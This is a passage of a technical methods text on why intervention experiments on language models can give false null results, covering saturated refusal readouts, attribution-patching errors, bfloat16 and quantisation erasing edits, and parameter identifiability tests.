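Saturation can also produce erratic results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping activations between paired requests that differed in harmfulness changed a refusal score in inconsistent directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same kind of swap in OLMo-3 gave a clear shift of −0.083. The Llama patch was working despite its erratic effect on the refusal score, because it consistently moved a second outcome, the model's moral judgement of the request.

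Reblitz-Richardson blames saturation, because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. The variation also grew with the severity of the requests. Saturation explains the missing average shift better than the scatter, since a readout at its ceiling would normally give differences close to zero. The second outcome shows that the patch had some effect, but doesn't by itself show why the refusal score was erratic.

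Removing harmful content from Llama's activations lowered the refusal score by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14, but by only 0.014 at layer 16, probably because earlier layers had already determined that the model would refuse. A null result at one layer could therefore mean that the patch came too late, which a sweep over earlier layers would reveal.

### When a positive control looks like chance

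Some readouts compare directions inside the model instead of measuring its output. A common one is the length of a unit vector's projection onto a subspace, which is 1 if the vector lies in the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Reblitz-Richardson measured this at a token just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct starts its reply, to test whether directions related to refusal lie in a three-dimensional subspace for moral content.

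The positive control held out each moral direction in turn and projected it onto the subspace. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Because even known moral directions would have failed the test, a low score for refusal couldn't show that refusal was unrelated to morality.

The cause was that the activations at this token varied in only a few directions. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes, the effective number of dimensions is the participation ratio

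$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

which was 14.7 here. A random direction's typical projection onto three dimensions is then about $\sqrt{3/14.7}\approx0.45$, right in the range of the positive control. With 1,000 effective dimensions, it would be about 0.05, and a score of 0.45 would stand out.

The remedy is to run the positive control at the exact position of the measurement and to make no claim that a change is absent if the control fails. The control passed at tokens inside the request, where the participation ratio was at least 40. A low participation ratio isn't enough to reject a position, though, because the ratio was also low in gpt-oss-20b and the control still passed, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.48.

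The threshold itself can also saturate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.92, so almost nothing could have exceeded it. One of the model's several thousand dimensions carried 59% of the variance in its activations, and random directions with the same covariance mostly pointed along it. A rough calculation gives the same number. Suppose the subspace contains that dimension and the other 41% of the variance is spread thinly. The square of a standard normal variable is below 3.84 in 95% of cases, so the threshold is about

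$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59\times3.84}{0.59\times3.84+0.41}}\approx0.92$$

The calculation depends on the subspace containing the dominant dimension. For Llama-3.1-8B, where the largest dimension carries 32%, the calculation would give 0.80, but the measured threshold was 0.36.

A threshold close to 1 is a sign of this problem. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before choosing the random directions, or removing every dimension that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. These two corrections can give conflicting results. In one test, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the controls scored 0.10 after rescaling, but after removal the refusal direction scored 0.21 and the controls scored 0.45 to 0.55. When this happens, neither result is reliable, and the researcher needs to measure at a different position or with a different prompt format.

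All of this evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and each failure was established in only one or two of those models. The paper also includes only the failures that someone noticed, so it can't show how many its checks would miss.

### Gradient approximations of patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. For one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, that would mean 2.7 billion runs to test every neuron at every position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If $a$ is a component's activation, $a'$ its value on the other prompt and $\mathcal{M}$ the readout, the estimate is

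$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)^{\top}\,\nabla_a\mathcal{M}$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Researchers then check the components with the largest estimated effects by patching them. This reveals components whose effects the gradient exaggerated, but not those it missed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common reasons for such misses.

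One is a flat region of the softmax. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the score of one exceeds that of the other by 8. Its attention weight is 0.9997, and the slope there is only 0.000335. If a patch lowers the score difference to −2, the attention weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.880. The gradient estimate is

$$-10\times0.000335\approx-0.003$$

which is more than 260 times too small. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less than the cost of two forward passes.

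The other reason is that a component's direct effect on the output can be cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 11% changes it to −0.999 and the total to 0.001, which makes the component look a hundred times less important. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. When the gradient is blocked at the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the estimate is the direct effect of 1.

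In the main example on Pythia-12B, recalculating the softmax accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Among neurons, blocking gradients recovered three large misses. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so it must have another explanation, perhaps cancellation between indirect paths.

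Later work looked for a general sign that an estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{higher-order terms}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect, $\delta=a'-a$, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the readout with respect to the activation. They found that the curvature of the whole network after the patched component was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based only on the component itself therefore fail.

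The reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by that of the gradient estimate. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect, but its gradient estimate ranked 27th and was too small by a factor of 4.4. Its score was 1.32, above the suggested flagging threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%. But it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

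Adding the second-order term to the estimate moved the head up to 12th place. But in the softmax example, it would improve the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.020, because the curvature is also tiny at the starting point. The reliability score there would be about 5, so it would flag the problem even though the correction can't fix it. Dividing the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.95, close to the true value of −0.88.

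Zhang and Wang saw a similar difference on the name task in Pythia-410M. For the five most important components, the average error was 22% with the plain gradient, 47% after a single correction and 18% after a five-step correction. On questions about facts, errors in Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 53% to 49%. A small estimated effect is therefore weak evidence of a small true effect, and anyone reporting a null result for a particular component should patch it directly.

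### Edits that rounding erases

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. As Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, explain, the gap between neighbouring values near a weight $w$ is

$$u(w)=2^{\lfloor\log_2|w|\rfloor-7}$$

For $w=0.05$, the logarithm is about −4.3, which rounds down to −5, so the gap, or step, is $2^{-12}\approx0.000244$. The closest storable value to 0.05 is 205 steps, or 0.050049. Adding 0.0001 gives 205.41 steps, which rounds back to 205, and the edit disappears. Adding 0.00013 gives 205.53 steps, which rounds up to 206, so the stored change is almost twice the intended one.

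The same edit of 0.0001 would still change a weight near 0.01, where the gap is 0.000061. Rounding can therefore erase the part of an edit that falls on large weights and keep the rest. Rounding also affects activations. If a coordinate of the residual stream is 200, the gap is 1, and a steering vector that adds 0.4 to that coordinate doesn't change it.

Repeating the edit doesn't help if the computer rounds the weight each time. A thousand additions of 0.0001 should raise the weight from 0.05 to 0.15, but in bfloat16 it doesn't change. If the software keeps a 32-bit master copy, the additions accumulate there, and the bfloat16 version changes after the second addition. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) makes the same distinction between updates that are permanently lost and those that are only delayed.

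*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) examined 12 open codebases for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Nine had a default or documented recipe that trained bfloat16 weights without a 32-bit copy. In Singh's own training runs without the copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to the bfloat16 weights.

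The training loss fell even without the 32-bit copy, so it didn't show the problem. At a tenth of the default learning rate, the model π0.5 succeeded on 5.1% of its tasks without the copy and 80.9% with it. At the default rate, the figures were 89.0% and 97.7%. The large gap at the lower rate comes from models that had not finished learning, but both comparisons used the same data and number of steps. A researcher who saw only the 5.1% result might have concluded that this kind of training doesn't work at low learning rates.

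Singh's check is to save the weights before an update and count how many stored values are identical afterwards. The comparison should be exact or take the number format into account. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) warns that a fixed tolerance misreports the share of unchanged weights, because the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values depends on their size. Near 0.0005, for example, a weight can move two bfloat16 values away and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001.

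A check can also miss a change when it compares only results from rounded copies of the weights. In reinforcement learning, the training software often keeps 32-bit weights and sends a bfloat16 copy to a separate program that generates text. Gao and Gao found that one update raised accuracy on a set of 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84 when the generating program used 32-bit weights. The bfloat16 version stayed at 0.19 for three updates. Standard checks compare probabilities from the trainer and the generator, but both programs calculate them from rounded weights, so the probabilities agree even when the 32-bit weights have moved far from the rounded ones.

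Gao and Gao propose rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. The edit of 0.0001 in the example would then have a 41% chance of moving the weight up one step. This works for training, where many small updates add up. For a single edit, keeping the model in 32-bit precision during the test is simpler.

### Edits lost in quantisation

Quantisation stores weights with even fewer bits to save memory. In the simplest version, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, use for their analysis, a block of weights has a step size of

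$$s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 0.4, the step is 0.0031 with 8 bits and 0.05 with 4 bits, or 16 times larger. Suppose an edit changes a weight by 0.001, and the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries. The edit then changes the stored value with a probability of 32% at 8 bits and 2% at 4 bits.

Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget certain material. Methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities left it with on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. They attribute this to the methods changing the weights so little that the original and edited models have mostly the same weights once quantised. Someone who tested only the 4-bit version would conclude that the unlearning had barely worked.

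Compression can also degrade edits to individual facts. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues edited Llama-3 8B in batches of 50 facts and compressed it to between 8 and 2 bits. The edits deteriorated most between 4 and 2 bits, though compression that severe also damages the rest of the model. Editing before quantising worked better with the GPTQ quantisation method, while quantising first worked better with AWQ.

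Some interventions are less fragile under quantisation. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports an unlearning score of 0.770 at 16 bits, 0.762 at 8 bits and 0.748 at 4 bits. The score may hold up because the method learns gates instead of relying on small changes spread across the weights.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) checks for the problem by reporting the share of edited weights that changed by at least half a quantisation step. This is only a rough guide, because a smaller change can cross a rounding boundary and a change of just over half a step may not. Quantising the original and edited models and counting the stored values that differ gives the exact share. The behavioural test should use the version of the model that the claim is about.

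### Interventions that never took place

Researchers often change activations with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation. The hook may modify a tensor that the model doesn't use afterwards. For example, a program might calculate attention weights for display while a faster routine computes the head's output separately. Changing the displayed weights then has no effect on the head's output. A hook can also create a modified tensor but fail to return it, so the model continues with the original.

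A cache can prevent a readout from registering a real change to a model. When a model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a researcher edits a key matrix after the model has processed the prompt, new tokens still attend to the prompt's old keys. An evaluation program may also save answers under the model's name and return them after the weights have changed.

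Similar mistakes happen when there is more than one copy of the weights. A script may edit the weights in memory and then load the original file for the test, or edit one copy while a separate program generates text with a different one. A researcher who inspects the edited copy will find the edit there, even though the tested model doesn't have it.

Reading the code may not reveal the problem. After reading the code for SmolVLA, a small robotics model, Singh had judged its default settings safe from rounding. A check of the running model showed that 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in bfloat16. The program accepted an option for 32-bit weights but ignored it.

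The typical sign of an unapplied intervention is that every logit stays bit-for-bit identical. Even changing the key biases, whose effect softmax cancels, left small rounding differences in the hidden states. But an intervention on an inactive neuron or an unused expert can also leave every bit unchanged, so identical logits are a reason to check the script and don't prove that it failed. Some hardware also gives slightly different results on each run, so a tiny difference doesn't prove that the intervention was applied.

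A better check is to read the tensor from the running model where the next operation uses it and compare it with the intended value. For a weight edit, this means inspecting the weights in the program that produces the test outputs, after any conversion or quantisation. For an edit to the keys, the researcher should also clear the cache and process the prompt again.

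## Testing whether a parameter can affect the readout at all

An intervention may be unable to affect the readout even when the software applies it correctly. Researchers can test for this by working out how the observables depend on the parameter. Most of these tests take fewer resources than the experiment itself, and several need no experimental results.

### Looking for an invariance on paper

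To run this test, a researcher needs the model's formulas, the intervention and the readout. The researcher replaces the parameter $\theta$ with $\theta+\delta$ and works through the formulas one at a time until $\delta$ cancels or reaches the readout. If $\delta$ cancels for every value of $\delta$ and every input, as it does for a key bias in GPT-2, no experiment with that readout can find an effect of changing $\theta$.

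The usual mistake is to use a different model's formulas. A configuration file normally shows whether a model has rotary embedding, normalised keys or learned sinks, any of which breaks the argument that key biases cannot affect the readout. Another mistake is to treat an approximate invariance as exact. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) studies weight changes that preserve a network's function, but leaves out those that involve normalisation layers, partly because the small constant in these layers' divisor can make the invariance inexact.

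Failing to find an invariance doesn't prove that there is none, especially if it involves several parameters at once. Wieland and colleagues describe a compromise that Joubert and colleagues developed for biological models. It uses numerical derivatives to pick out parameters that might be non-identifiable, then does the algebra only for those. In a model with 75 parameters, it found two groups of non-identifiable parameters and rewrote the model without them in minutes. The same order makes sense for a neural network, where computing derivatives is much faster than doing the algebra.

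### Computing the sensitivities

Let $y_i$ be one observable on one input. The Jacobian $S$ has a row for each $y_i$ and a column for each parameter:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\theta_j}$$

A small change $u$ to the parameters changes the observables by about $Su$. If each observable has independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher information matrix is

$$F=\frac{S^{\top}S}{\sigma^2},\qquad u^{\top}Fu=\frac{\lVert Su\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

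so $F$ is singular exactly when some non-zero $u$ gives $Su=0$. This connects the Jacobian to Rothenberg's condition for local identifiability. Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, cite a similar classical condition, a derivative matrix of full rank, for models that economists fit by matching averages.

As an example, take an attention head with the query $q=(1,0)$ and the keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,1)$. Add a query bias $\beta$ and a key bias $b$, both initially zero. If the two tokens have values of 1 and 0, the head's output is its attention weight on the first token:

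$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}},\qquad s_j=(q+\beta)\cdot(k_j+b)$$

Without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the scores are 1 and 0, so the output is 0.731. It rises with $s_1$ at a rate of $0.731\times0.269=0.197$ and falls with $s_2$ at the same rate.

The first coordinate of $\beta$ raises only $s_1$, so its derivative is 0.197. The second raises only $s_2$, so its derivative is −0.197. The first coordinate of $b$ raises both scores equally, so its derivative is $0.197-0.197=0$, and the second changes neither score, so its derivative is also 0.

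Now add a second input with the query $(0,1)$ and the keys $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Both scores are 1, the weights are equal and the slope is 0.25. The first coordinate of $\beta$ raises $s_1$ by twice as much as $s_2$, so its derivative is $0.25\times(2-1)=0.25$. The other three derivatives are zero. With the columns in the order $\beta_1,\beta_2,b_1,b_2$, the two inputs give

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.197&-0.197&0&0\\0.25&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

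On the first input alone, raising both coordinates of $\beta$ together has no effect, so $(1,1,0,0)$ is a flat direction. Adding the second input removes it. The last two columns are zero for every input because the key bias cancels in the formula. A flat direction that disappears when the researcher adds inputs came from the choice of inputs, but one that remains is a reason to look for an invariance algebraically.

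As in the toy model, a flat direction doesn't always mean that a parameter has no effect. A value bias and an output bias can offset each other, which creates a flat direction, but each would add a column of ones to $S$. A parameter with no first-order effect has a column of zeros.

For a language model that samples tokens, the Fisher matrix doesn't need an invented noise level. If $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the logits on input $x$ and $p_x$ is the vector of token probabilities, then

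$$F=\sum_x J_x^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p_x)-p_xp_x^{\top}\big)J_x$$

The matrix in brackets maps an equal shift of all logits to zero. Its entries are also tiny when one token has nearly all the probability, so a saturated readout makes every parameter look unimportant.

### Making this work for a large model

The full Jacobian $S$ of a language model is far too large to store. For GPT-2 small, with about 117 million parameters and 50,257 logits, $S$ would have almost six quadrillion entries for 1,000 next-token predictions. Software can calculate the Jacobian-vector product $Su$ for any chosen $u$ without building $S$. It runs the model forward once and computes, alongside each intermediate value, the rate at which that value changes along $u$. This takes a small multiple of the compute of an ordinary run.

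For a change to a key bias, the scores in one row all change at the same rate $r$. The rate of change of each attention weight is then

$$\dot\alpha_j=\alpha_j\Big(\dot s_j-\sum_m\alpha_m\dot s_m\Big)=\alpha_j(r-r)=0$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The zero appears at the softmax, before the calculation reaches the rest of the network.

To screen all parameters at once, a researcher can run the model backwards, as in training. One backward pass gives $S^{\top}w$, the derivatives of a weighted sum of the observables with respect to every parameter. Equal weights are a poor choice. If a parameter raises a logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average gradient is zero. Giving each observable a random sign avoids this, because the average of the squared result over many random draws is

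$$E\big[(S^{\top}w)_j^2\big]=\sum_i S_{ij}^2$$

which is zero only if parameter $j$ has a zero derivative for every observable.

Finding some flat direction in a large model means very little. With one logit difference on each of 1,000 prompts, $S$ has only 1,000 rows, so all but 1,000 of the 117 million independent directions must be flat. A more informative test is to check whether the direction in which the experiment will change the parameters stays flat on more varied inputs.

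Rounding also means that derivatives which should be zero often come out as small numbers, so the researcher has to decide how small a singular value (the amount by which $S$ stretches a particular direction) must be to count as zero. Suppose a Jacobian with 1,000 rows and four columns has singular values of 5, 0.3, 0.0002 and 0.0000001. The default cut-off in the numerical library NumPy is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times the relative spacing of the number format. This is about 0.0006 in 32-bit arithmetic, which gives the matrix two flat directions, and about $10^{-12}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, which gives it none.

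Recalculating the derivatives in 64-bit arithmetic would show whether the last two values come from rounding. To judge whether 0.0002 is large enough to matter, the researcher can choose the smallest output change of interest, $\epsilon$, and the largest reasonable parameter change, $R$. To first order, a parameter change no larger than $R$ along a direction with a singular value below $\epsilon/R$ changes the output by less than $\epsilon$. The result depends on the units, because expressing a parameter in units 1,000 times larger multiplies its column by 1,000, though a column of exact zeros stays zero.

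### Changing the parameter by increasing amounts

A derivative describes only very small changes, so a zero derivative does not show that a parameter has no effect. For $y=\theta^3x$, the derivative at $\theta=0$ is zero, yet different values of $\theta$ give different outputs. Rothenberg's result excludes such points by requiring the information matrix to have the same rank everywhere nearby. A trained network may not meet this condition. Its ReLU neurons may be inactive, and if a low-rank adapter starts with one factor at zero, changing the other factor has no effect until the first one changes.

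The remedy is to change the parameter in both directions, by amounts that span several orders of magnitude, and record the observable each time. The table shows four cases. In the second, a ReLU neuron starts with an input of −0.3. In the third, an attention head starts with a score difference of 8 between two tokens, and the change lowers that difference.

| What changes | By 0.01 | By 0.1 | By 1 | By 10 |
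|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key bias in the worked example, raised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An inactive neuron's bias, raised | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| A saturated head's score difference, lowered | −0.000003 | −0.00004 | −0.0006 | −0.88 |
| The first coordinate of the query bias, raised | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.150 | 0.269 |

The entries are changes in the neuron's output or in the first token's attention weight. A researcher who tested no change larger than 0.1 could mistake the neuron's inactivity for an invariance and the saturated head for an unimportant one. Lowering the neuron's bias instead would produce no change in its output at any size.

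For a fixed input, if a random change to a parameter leaves the output exactly the same, then with probability one every change to that parameter does. This holds for networks built from softmax, GELU and RMSNorm, because their outputs are analytic functions of their weights, as long as the arithmetic is exact. It fails for ReLU and for the routers in mixture-of-experts models, because their output can be constant over one range and then change. For those parts, several random changes with no effect are weaker evidence that the parameter cannot affect the output.

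Making a weight enormous can damage any model. If an effect appears only at 1,000 times the weight's normal size, it shows that the weight can affect the readout, but it is little evidence of what the weight does in normal use. The size at which an effect first appears is therefore worth reporting.

### Following the change through the network

If the readout still doesn't move, the researcher can look for where the change disappears by running the model twice on the same tokens, once with the change and once without. The researcher saves the intermediate tensors from both runs in the order the model computes them, then computes the ratio $\lVert a'-a\rVert/\lVert a\rVert$ for each tensor $a$ and its counterpart $a'$.

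A key-bias edit in GPT-2 changes the keys and the raw scores, but not the attention weights or anything after them. If the code edited the wrong copy of the model, the keys and scores would not change either. The logits stay the same in both cases, so they can't be used on their own to tell the two apart.

| Cause of the null result | Last place with a difference | First place without one |
|---|---|---|
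| The software never applied the edit | None | The weights of the running model |
| The edit changed a key bias in GPT-2 | The raw attention scores | The attention weights |
| The edit changed the output row of an inactive neuron | The weights | The output of the feed-forward block |
| A steering vector added a constant to GPT-2's residual stream | The residual stream | The output of the next LayerNorm |
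| Later components compensated fully | The outputs of those components | The final residual stream or the logits |
| The readout was too coarse | The logits | The top answer |

In a transformer, a change that is missing from one component's output can still reach later layers through the residual stream. For example, the constant in the fourth row is absent from the output of every LayerNorm but stays in the residual stream. A change is gone only when it is absent from everything that later steps use. Between two layers, this means the residual stream at every position and, when the model is generating text, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens.

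Fast attention routines often don't store the scores or attention weights, so comparing them requires a slower routine that does. The researcher should check that both routines give the same logits on the unmodified model. Recalculating the weights separately would show what they should have been, which may differ from what the fast routine used.

### Repeating the test in higher precision

The difference between two runs is rarely exactly zero, because rounding differs slightly. To separate rounding from a small real effect, the researcher can repeat both runs at higher precision. A real effect of $10^{-5}$ stays near $10^{-5}$, while a rounding difference of that size in 32-bit arithmetic should fall to around $10^{-14}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, which has 29 more binary digits of precision.

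Low precision can make an invariant parameter appear to have a large effect. Suppose a key bias adds 1,000 to two attention scores of 1 and 0, and the software stores scores in bfloat16. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 1,000 are 4 apart, so 1,001 and 1,000 are both stored as 1,000. The attention weights change from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.5 each. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, and the weights change by about 0.00001 at most. The effect shrinks with the spacing, so it comes from rounding.

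Kim's measurements show how much rounding error can remain in 32-bit arithmetic. Kim rescaled the weights of several models in ways that would leave their functions unchanged in exact arithmetic, and switched off TF32, a faster mode in which Nvidia's chips use fewer digits for matrix multiplication. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, no logit changed by more than 0.000015. In GPT-2 medium, the largest change was 0.0065, more than 400 times as much, though no top prediction changed. In GPT-2 large, one test changed 0.05% of the top predictions. A tolerance that suits one model could therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

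The test should run the original and edited models on the same fixed text. If the models generate their own text, a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. The researcher should also convert the model to higher precision before applying an edit, because converting afterwards doesn't restore digits lost when the edit was stored in 16 bits.

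### Profile likelihood and practical non-identifiability

The profile likelihood is the standard test for practical non-identifiability. As Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, define it, the profile for parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$\chi^2_{\text{PL}}(\theta_i)=\min_{\theta_{j\neq i}}\chi^2(\theta)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the sum of squared differences between data and model, each divided by its error variance, and the minimum comes from refitting all the other parameters. The 95% confidence interval contains the values at which the profile is less than 3.84 above its minimum.

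In the toy model $y=(a+b)x$ with a true sum of 5, refitting $b$ gives 5 when $a$ is fixed at 0 and −5 when $a$ is fixed at 10. The fit is equally good each time, so the profile is flat. Plotting $b$ against $a$ gives the line $b=5-a$, which shows that $b$ offsets any change in $a$.

A parameter can have a unique best estimate and still be practically non-identifiable. Suppose the effect of a steering vector at strength 1, as a share of its maximum effect, is $1-e^{-\theta}$. One measurement gives 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05, so the best estimate is $\theta=\ln20\approx3.0$. Below that estimate, the profile rises and crosses the 3.84 cutoff at $\theta=1.91$. Above it, the predicted share approaches 1, which is only one standard error from the measurement, so the profile levels off at 1 and never reaches the cutoff. The interval therefore runs from 1.91 to infinity. Four such measurements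 averaging 0.95 would raise that level to 4 and give the interval a finite upper end.

You can't see any of this from the curvature at the best estimate. The derivative of the prediction at that point is $e^{-3.0}=0.05$, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 1 and an interval from 1.04 to 4.96. Raue and colleagues point out that a curvature-based interval is always finite for a structurally identifiable parameter, so it can't be used to detect practical non-identifiability. The curvature-based interval also depends on how the researcher writes the parameter. Using $\ln\theta$ and converting back gives 1.56 to 5.76, whereas the profile gives the same interval either way.

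Raue and colleagues applied the method to a model of a cell-signalling pathway with seven unknown parameters. Four had flat profiles, and each profile took about a minute to compute. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* notes that the shallowness of a profile is a matter of degree. The choice of threshold can therefore affect such results. The threshold is 3.84 for one parameter at a time but 14.07 for an interval that must hold for seven parameters jointly, so a profile that levels off at 10 exceeds only the first.

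The method is rarely practical for a neural network's weights, because every point on the curve would require retraining the rest of the network. It would also test whether the weight is recoverable, not whether it has an effect. Profiles are more useful for small models of experimental results, such as a curve relating an intervention's strength to its effect.

### When a parameter exists only if there is an effect

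Such a curve often has one parameter for the size of the effect and another for its shape. Suppose the effect of steering at strength $t$ is

$$E(t)=A\,(1-e^{-\theta t})$$

If $A=0$, there is no effect at any strength, and $\theta$ has no meaning. The derivative with respect to $\theta$, $A\,t\,e^{-\theta t}$, is then zero at every strength, so the information matrix is singular exactly when the null hypothesis is true. Ordinary significance thresholds are derived under the assumption that this matrix is nonsingular.

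The statistician R. B. Davies analysed this problem in 1977 and 1987. For a fixed $\theta$, testing whether $A=0$ is straightforward. But researchers usually search for the $\theta$ that fits best, and the best of many test statistics exceeds an ordinary threshold far too often. The same thing happens when a researcher steers at each of 32 layers and reports the layer with the strongest effect, because the location of an effect exists only if there is an effect. With no effect anywhere and independent results, at least one layer would pass a two-sided 5% test with probability

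$$1-0.95^{32}\approx0.81$$

Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% would require a threshold of about 3.16 standard errors instead of 1.96. Results from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so this threshold is stricter than necessary.

Davies's 1977 solution takes the correlation into account. Let $Z(\tau)$ be the test statistic when the unidentified parameter has the value $\tau$, with a standard normal distribution if there is no effect. For its maximum to exceed $c$, the curve must either start above $c$ or cross it on the way up. Adding the probability of the first to the expected number of upward crossings gives

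$$P\Big(\max_\tau Z(\tau)>c\Big)\le P(Z>c)+\frac{e^{-c^2/2}}{2\pi}\int\lambda(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $\lambda(\tau)$ is the standard deviation of the slope of $Z$. The faster the statistic varies over the range, the more chances it has to cross. If the integral is 10, a one-sided 5% test needs a threshold of about 2.66 instead of 1.64. The 1987 paper extends the method to chi-squared statistics.

The bound needs a continuous parameter and a reasonable estimate of $\lambda$. For layers or attention heads, it is often simpler to shuffle the condition labels, repeat the whole search, and record the largest statistic each time. If the original maximum isn't unusual among these, the researcher has no evidence of an effect and shouldn't report the "best" layer or the fitted $\theta$ as a finding. Failing to estimate $\theta$ also wouldn't show that the shape of the curve is irrelevant, because without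 an effect there is no curve to measure.

### Testing the method with a change that preserves the function

Researchers can also use the known invariances to test methods for deciding which parts of a network matter. If a change to the weights leaves every output the same, a measure of what the network does should not change either. Kim applied this test to gradients, which researchers often use to rank attention heads and remove the lowest-scoring ones.

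The simplest change of basis between queries and keys multiplies a head's query weights and bias by $c$ and divides its key weights and bias by $c$. This divides the gradient of the query weights by $c$ and multiplies that of the key weights by $c$. Suppose a head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, and the loss depends only on their product, with derivative 1. The two gradients are then 3 and 2, with a combined length of 3.6. For $c=10$, the weights become 20 and 0.3, the gradients become 0.3 and 20, and the length becomes 20.0. Kim proves that, as long as all these gradients are non-zero, a suitable choice of scales can put the heads in any order by gradient length. An exactly zero gradient stays zero, so rescaling can't turn a first-order null into an effect.

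The researcher first applies a change that, in theory, leaves the function computed by the architecture exactly the same, then compares the logits of the two versions. If they differ by more than rounding error, the researcher stops, since the change may have altered the function. Comparing the two versions' scores, and the decisions based on them, can reveal something about the method only if the logits match. Finally, the researcher repeats the comparison with a score that the change can't affect.

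In Kim's 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, the two versions shared a median of one of their three top-ranked heads. The largest difference in accuracy after removing heads was in ELECTRA, a text encoder trained to classify film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. Before any heads were removed, its two versions agreed on every prediction in the 128 test examples, and their logits differed by at most 0.0000125. Kim then removed the 22 of 144 heads with the lowest gradients in each version. The two selections shared 18 heads, but accuracy fell to 50.92% with the selection that included every head in the last layer and only to 94.84% with the other.

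That test used scales from 0.125 to 10, far outside the range that training normally produces. In eight public models, balancing the two sides of each pair required scales between 0.837 and 1.077. Kim also tried a milder range of 0.5 to 2. For RoBERTa on a paraphrase task, pruning the two versions gave accuracies 17.89 percentage points apart, but on two other tasks the gap was below half a point. Kim suggests that ordinary variation between models is enough to change such conclusions, but the experiments don't establish this, because even the mild range allows a fourfold difference between heads, compared with about 1.3-fold in the public models. The experiments do show that the ranking depends on something other than the network's function. Some compression tools also rescale weights deliberately before later steps use gradients.

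Three alternatives gave the same top three heads for both versions in all 66 tests: ablating each head and measuring the effect on the output, balancing the query and key weights before calculating gradients, and multiplying the size of each set of weights by the size of its gradient. For the query weight in the example, this product is 6 in both versions ($2\times3=20\times0.3=6$). But a score can agree across versions without being useful, as ranking heads by their position in the file would. Kim also notes that a selection based on balanced weights can still harm accuracy.

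Ablation can fail the test too when the change mixes components instead of only rescaling them. Researchers sometimes remove individual components of a low-rank adapter, whose update is the product $BA$. Each component is a column of $B$ times the matching row of $A$. If both matrices are the $2\times2$ identity, deleting the first component removes a matrix of size 1. The following factors have the same product:

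$$B'=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A'=\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the first component now removes a matrix of size $\sqrt{1+10^2}\approx10.05$. Kim proves that a suitable choice of factors can give the removed matrix any size at or above the smallest non-zero singular value of $BA$. The effect of deleting "component 1" therefore depends on how training happened to factor the update. A null result for that component applies only to those factors, unless the researcher has fixed a rule for choosing them.

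## Showing that an experiment could have detected an effect

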